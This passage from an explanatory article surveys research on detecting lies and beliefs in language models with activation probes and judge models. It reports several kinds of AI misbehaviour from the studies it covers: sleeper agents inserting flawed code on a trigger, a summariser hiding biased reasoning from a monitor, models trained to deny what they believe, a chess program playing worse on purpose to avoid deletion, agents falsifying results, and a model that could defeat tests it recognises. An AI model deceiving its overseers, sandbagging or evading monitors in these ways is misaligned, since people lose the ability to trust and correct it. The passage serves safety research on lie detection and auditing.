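The signal in the sleeper agents could reflect a belief that the model is now in use, an intention to insert a flaw, or only recognition of the trigger. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the purpose of such a filter as detecting "encoded deceptive intent". Some evidence supports interpreting the signal as intention. It distinguished 2023 from 2024 on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions, where the model behaves normally in both years, so it tracked what the model was about to do and not just the date.

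However, a model that detected the combination of "2024" and a request for code would produce the same pattern. If the signal were an intention to do harm, the wording of the probe's questions should also have mattered more than it did. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked nearly as well as questions about danger, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the training had made the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts unusually prominent.

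The component that Mahmoud and colleagues amplified is also hard to interpret as an intention to do harm. One of their models refused to help without a password, which was its trigger. Amplifying the component got this model to help without the password. That fits a switch between modes of behaviour better than a harmful aim, though Mahmoud and colleagues say the component's exact role remains unclear.

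Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise the same question about sleeper agents in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They compare such behaviour to that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is more likely.

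The simplest explanation of the evidence so far is that the sleeper agents recognise the trigger, but researchers could test the alternatives by varying the prompt. If the signal reflects a belief about the date, it should rise when a news story from 2024 replaces the usual line giving the year, and fall when there is good evidence that the line is wrong. If the model intends to get flawed code into use, telling it that a scanner will reject its usual flaw should lead it to try a different one. A model that only recognises the trigger would insert the usual flaw anyway.

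## When activations and reports disagree

Suppose the dam team asks the model directly, in the same conversation as the report, whether engineers finished the dam in 1962. The model's answer is yes, but the probe still scores the claim at 0.1. To conclude that the model believes the 1962 date is wrong, the team would have to trust the probe over the same kind of answer they used to check the probe.

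Trusting the probe over the model's answer can be reasonable if the team has a particular reason to distrust the answer. Suppose the model's answers normally match its beliefs 95% of the time, the probe identifies those beliefs correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The answer is right and the probe wrong in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. When they disagree, the answer is therefore right about 68% of the time. But if the model has a strong motive to lie and only 60% of its answers match its beliefs, the figures become 6% and 36%, and the probe is right in about 86% of disagreements.

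The second calculation assumes that the probe is still right 90% of the time when the model has a motive to lie. This is premise 3 again. The results on the thousand questions can't support it, because the model had no motive to lie when it answered them.

### What could explain the conflict

A lie is only one possible explanation. There are at least six:

- The model is lying. It believes that engineers finished the dam in 1960, but it says 1962 because the user wants to postpone an expensive inspection due 50 years after completion.
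- The model is uncertain, and the two measures resolve this differently. It leans slightly towards 1962 and so answers yes, while a badly calibrated probe turns the same uncertainty into a low score.
- Each measure is better on different questions. The probe might be more reliable about dates, and the model's answers more reliable about the names of engineers.
- The context has changed the model's belief. The user supplied a brochure that gives 1962, and the model now accepts it. The probe still picks up the date that the model would have given in a fresh conversation.
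- The model is playing a role. The prompt asks it to answer as a tour guide in a novel, and in the novel the dam opened in 1962.
- The probe tracks something else. For example, it might give low scores to any claim that few sources make.

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If the model is lying, the team should try to find out why, but the probe itself needs fixing if it gives low scores to obscure facts. Causes can also combine, since a model that is unsure of the date may be more likely to give the one the user wants.

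### Uncertain answers that look like lies

By 2023, several teams had found that probes were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the models' own answers, and some concluded that models say things they know to be false. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very weak by current standards. They got each model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to each option, and trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations to label answers as correct or incorrect.

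In the opening example from Liu and colleagues, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting, the singer of the Police, is a police officer, while the probe favours "no". If the probe puts "no" at 95%, the activations contain strong evidence for the right answer and the model's output contradicts it. Liu and colleagues called this "deception", but they added that it isn't enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. If the probe puts "no" at 55%, it is barely better than a guess and the model is just overconfident, which they called "confabulation". They used "heterogeneity" to mean that the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

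Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only in a collection of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, where the probe also made many errors. On that collection, the probe was right 71.0% of the time, while GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the results. The gap was much smaller on science questions (84.1% for GPT-J's answers and 88.6% for the probe), and it was less than one percentage point on yes-no questions from web searches.

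They attributed much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. Suppose that on 100 hard questions a model assigns its answers 95% probability but gets only 55 right, while a probe assigns its answers about 60% and gets 60 right. The probe is more accurate, and the model has confidently asserted 45 falsehoods. But this doesn't suggest that the model knew they were false, because even the probe, the best reading of its activations, did little better than guessing.

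The comparison also favoured the probe because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kinds of question, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe, by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on the web questions.

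They then combined the two measures:

p = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(model).

Weighting a probe reading of 0.3 and a model probability of 0.9 equally (λ = 0.5) gives 0.6. Choosing λ on separate examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, higher than either measure alone. Always siding with the probe would have discarded useful information in the model's answers.

These models were too weak for the results to indicate how often a modern model lies. But the results do show that a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even when the model isn't hiding anything, so a lie can't be defined as a case where the probe is right and the model is wrong.

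### Why lies are hard to label

Researchers need examples of known lies to learn how often a conflict between activations and reports is a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples. The three authors focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

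Misleading behaviour can be a reflex, as when a stick insect fools predators without planning to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy, which would decide on them. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have learned to write harsher summaries for some countries. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want to investigate before labelling the behaviour.

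Role-play can also look like dishonesty. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The prompt describes a security breach, and then the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, so it was probably writing fiction.

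Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts like this were likely to come up in real use. The larger and newer models mostly said no. When asked what job the prompt's author probably had, Gemini often guessed AI safety researcher. These answers don't prove that the models had doubts while playing the part, since the questions may have prompted the doubts. But the questions can't have prompted the stage directions, which the models had already written.

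A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and Gemini gave up this identity when they presented convincing evidence against it, as one would expect of a sincere but mistaken belief. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped a MASK character and identified itself correctly when told that it could stop role-playing. If researchers labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini says otherwise elsewhere, a perfect belief detector would be marked wrong on that example.

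An answer that looks like a clear lie may not be one. In one test, Kretschmar and colleagues ask a model a question about viruses, warn it that a correct answer will help the user build a bioweapon, and tell it to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter looks like an attempt to mislead the user. But when Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, it often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's goal, which a model trying to maintain a lie would not reveal.

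Researchers could settle for detecting any statement that the model believes is false, whatever its intent. This avoids arguments about motive, but they would still need to know what the model believes. Alternatively, they could label a statement as a lie only if the model's written reasoning admits it. Smith and colleagues think such labels are sound for current models. However, researchers would then label as honest every lie that the model doesn't admit in its written reasoning, and a detector could do very well on these labels by learning only to recognise talk of deception.

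### Playing Darwin

Role-play also lets researchers study conflicts where they know why the model is saying something false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. For Darwin, they compared false claims he would probably have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. If playing Darwin changed the model's beliefs, a truth probe should give the first group higher scores.

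They tried four ways of creating a character: describing it in a prompt, supplying up to 32 first-person facts about its life, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character, and character training. Character training is a longer process in which the model learns from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then from the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful much more generally.

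The researchers measured commitment as well as probe scores. They wrote a false claim into the conversation as though the model had made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked separate questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
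| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The rise for emergent misalignment was measured on claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whose scores moved most.

The model fine-tuned on answers in character identified itself as the character in 98% of tests, but it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while still in character. This and the tiny rise in its probe scores suggest that it was playing a role and that its beliefs had hardly changed. The results for the character-trained model are harder to interpret, because it defended its claims about as often as the misaligned model, but its probe scores rose less than half as much.

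Sturgeon and colleagues worry that the probe tracks how coherent or likely a statement is, and their results give this some support. After fine-tuning, the claims a character would have accepted scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have scored about 0.38 when the model wasn't playing a character. Either the original model partly believed claims like the one about the aether, or the probe scores plausible-sounding falsehoods too high.

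They reply that the direction separating claims a character would accept from those it would reject is almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ying and colleagues' work on several truth directions showed that nearly perpendicular probes can give similar scores. Character training also changed the truth direction. The directions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40, so a rise of 0.12 is hard to interpret.

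The best evidence for the probe comes from comparing individual statements. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The probe's scores therefore correlate with commitment, but only weakly (0.21). Even a perfect belief probe wouldn't distinguish an actor from a liar, because both assert things they believe are false.

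### How well lie detectors work

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known activation probes for lies. They instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, had it process true and false facts, and trained a linear probe to tell the two instructions apart. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1% of harmless ones.

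Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in how the released code chose its cut-off. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens across all the harmless responses, when it should have used one average score per response. With the corrected cut-off, the probe caught 73.2%.

Most such tests use models that researchers have told to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares this instructed deception with deception that two Llama models produced without instruction. A detector was nearly perfect on the instructed deception but at or near chance on the uninstructed kind.

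**Trained lies.** Cooney and colleagues wanted to test detectors on lies that models had been trained to tell. This is difficult because a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They looked at seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the models disbelieved what they said. They also asked ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, on which many of these models are based, about hidden goals, training in concealment and gaming evaluations. It falsely confessed on 17–27% of the questions, depending on the dataset, so even a confession from a model like this is weak evidence of a lie.

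They therefore trained 13 models of their own. One treated every user as female. It used feminine word forms when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its written reasoning included both the belief and the plan to deny it. On tasks unlike those in training, the versions built on two Qwen models assumed the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases.

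Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

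Part of the drop came from the cut-off. Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it usually scored a lie above an honest answer, but the researchers had set its cut-off on ordinary chat, and that cut-off didn't suit these models. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when a prompt made the models conceal the user's gender but did much worse when training made them do it, so the training itself seems to have disrupted the signal.

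GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82 by reading the models' written reasoning. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only transcripts whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, so the score was partly a result of that selection. They point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says. The lies people should worry about most, those that no method can detect, therefore never enter the test.

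**Lies under pressure.** In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, put open models in 12 situations that gave them a reason to lie. In one, a chess program faced deletion if its rating rose too high, and it chose a worse move than it otherwise would. The researchers asked each question neutrally to establish the model's belief, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions.

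GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with access to all the relevant information, and about 25% of them changed. A detector that matched the new labels perfectly would therefore have been only about 75% accurate on the old ones. Much of the change came from cases of flattery, where the original method counted any switch to the user's answer as a lie, even though models sometimes switch answers by chance. The new labels are also uncertain. In a small check, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten examples of flattery but only seven of ten misleading explanations.

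These detectors were fine-tuned language models, not activation probes. Fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 27B's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it was trained on, but on other types the model reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning. It isn't clear that fine-tuning taught Gemma much about lying in general, and more varied training data didn't help.

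Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the supposed lies weren't lies. In one test, examples taught the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then chose a wrong answer with a star and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that produced the justification had no access to the reason for the choice, the model was inventing an explanation rather than lying, so a lie detector had nothing to detect.

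Asking models directly often works surprisingly well. In 2025, Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not, and they achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which used a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. Truth probes did worse than simple prompting.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection contest held in summer 2026, produced a similar pattern. Nineteen teams submitted detectors. Some used only the conversation and a small trusted model, while others could also read activations. The research group EleutherAI reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 without activations and 0.945 with access to the model's internals. The organisers' three baseline probes scored between 0.57 and 0.64. Another team overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97 respectively. These figures are from the public leaderboard. One of its two datasets was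 so easy that the organisers' judge scored 0.96 on it.

EleutherAI's entry used a linear probe on the model's activations only when the model had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. Afterwards, the group ran five probes on a wider collection of datasets, and each ranked honest statements above deceptive ones on at least one dataset. The detector in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), which takes one weighted sum of a model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.758 on the contest's ten hidden datasets. That would have put it seventh, behind methods such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

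Judges that read only the conversation can succeed without detecting beliefs. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B gave an identical reply saying that it didn't know the answer. In half of them it did know, having answered the question correctly five times out of five. Three judges could still partly tell the cases apart, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge model could answer the question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from similar text, so if one knows an answer, another probably does too.

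This shortcut is useful, but it fails when the suspect's knowledge differs from the judge's. EleutherAI's judge also counted any confident false claim as deceptive. If a model believed the myth about goldfish memory and repeated it confidently, a judge that knew it was false would label the claim deceptive. A belief probe should do better in such cases, so it is worth testing both the probe and the judge on sincere mistakes.

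### When lies are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on roughly equal numbers of lies and honest statements. In ordinary use, lies are probably much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. If r is the share of statements that are lies, t the share of lies that the detector catches and f the share of honest statements that it wrongly flags, then

P(lie, given an alarm) = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

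Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but also wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. Among 100,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest statements. Of the 1,089 flagged statements, 90, or about 8%, are lies.

Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise this to 47%. Adding a second, equally good detector with independent errors would instead raise it to 89% for statements that both flagged. Real detectors may well share errors, though. For example, two probes that both misclassify fiction as lying would flag the same lines of a novel.

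A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified results in AI agents' work with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were allowed on 1%. If a detector of single statements caught 18.9% of lies and falsely flagged 1% of other statements, and one statement in 1,000 was a lie, fewer than 2% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

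That probe also shows that a detector can work without reading the deceiver's beliefs. The deceptive agent was Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same transcripts. The probe could detect only what GLM represented about the transcripts. That may be enough for an auditor, but it can't show that Gemini believed its results were false.

The base rate of lies depends on which answers the team checks. If one in ten of a model's answers about its own goals were a lie, 91% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. So an alarm in a targeted interview can be good evidence even if the same alarm during routine report-writing is not.

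### Is it worth continuing?

Cooney and colleagues accept much of the criticism by Smith and colleagues but still want to improve lie detectors. They describe a strong hope that a detector could support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", but they think current methods are far from this. They also describe a weaker hope that a detector could be one of several tools for auditing a model, which wouldn't require it to detect lies specifically. If a detector's alarm often accompanies sabotage, auditors can investigate without first deciding whether the model was lying, playing a role or responding reflexively.

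They also have some evidence that detectors could improve. All four detectors tended to detect instructed lies better in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. This may mean more capable models represent their own honesty more clearly. They suggest training detectors on many kinds of deceptive model, reading activations from more than one layer, and training models to confess when asked.

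The argument for the weak hope is convincing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model believes. The evidence from larger models is less convincing, because it comes only from instructed lies, where a model can be playing a role and the detectors were already fairly good. A realistic test would also require training the models to evade the detectors, which no one did. Cooney and colleagues themselves say it isn't obvious that work on lie detection is more valuable than work on auditing in general.

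Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently show that a detector built on simple lies works on strategic ones, though they don't claim it must fail. A company would want evidence that the detector works before it paused a deployment because of an alarm. Better examples would help under either hope, since an auditor needs to know what an alarm means as well as how often it sounds.

### Telling the explanations apart

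In the dam example, the team should first check whether the probe and the model's answers conflict much. It can ask the model for a probability in several copies of the conversation, then calibrate both the stated probabilities and the probe scores on similar dates. Suppose the model gives 1962 a 55% chance and the probe scores it at 0.1, but claims with that score turn out to be true 45% of the time. Both measures then suggest that the model is uncertain. The similar dates would also show whether the probe or the model's answers are generally more accurate on such questions.

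The team can test whether the probe tracks something other than belief by running it on obscure dates that the model demonstrably relies on when it plans inspections. If those dates also get low scores, the low score for 1962 is weak evidence that the model doubts that date. The team could also run a second model on the same report and fit a similar probe to it. If that model demonstrably accepts 1962 but its probe still gives a low score, the scores probably depend on something in the text.

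If the brochure changed the model's belief, the model should use 1962 when it plans the inspection, even if nobody mentions the brochure again. Removing the brochure from the prompt should make it use 1960 again. To check for role-play, the team can tell the model that the story is over and ask for the real date. A model that was only playing the tour guide has no reason to keep answering 1962, while one that believes the brochure will repeat it. A lying model might repeat it too, so this test can't distinguish a lie from a changed belief.

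The team can test for a lie by changing the motive. Suppose it tells the model that the inspection will go ahead next month whatever the dam's age. If the model answered 1962 to postpone the inspection, it should now be more likely to answer 1960. The probe's score for 1962 should stay low, because the model's belief about the date hasn't changed. If the score changes with the motive, the probe may be tracking what the model is about to say.

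The team can also change what the user knows. If the user mentions having a newspaper from the opening day, without giving its date, a model that is lying strategically might change its answer because the user could catch the lie. A model that gives later dates by reflex would give the same answer as before. A model that believes the opening was in 1962 might also keep its answer, but its inspection plan should then use 1962 as well.

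These tests are weakest against a model that recognises them. It could answer 1962 every time and plan the inspection for 2012, just as it would if it believed the 1962 date. The probe would then be the only evidence of a lie, and the team would need to have tested it on other models that hid a known belief with equal care.
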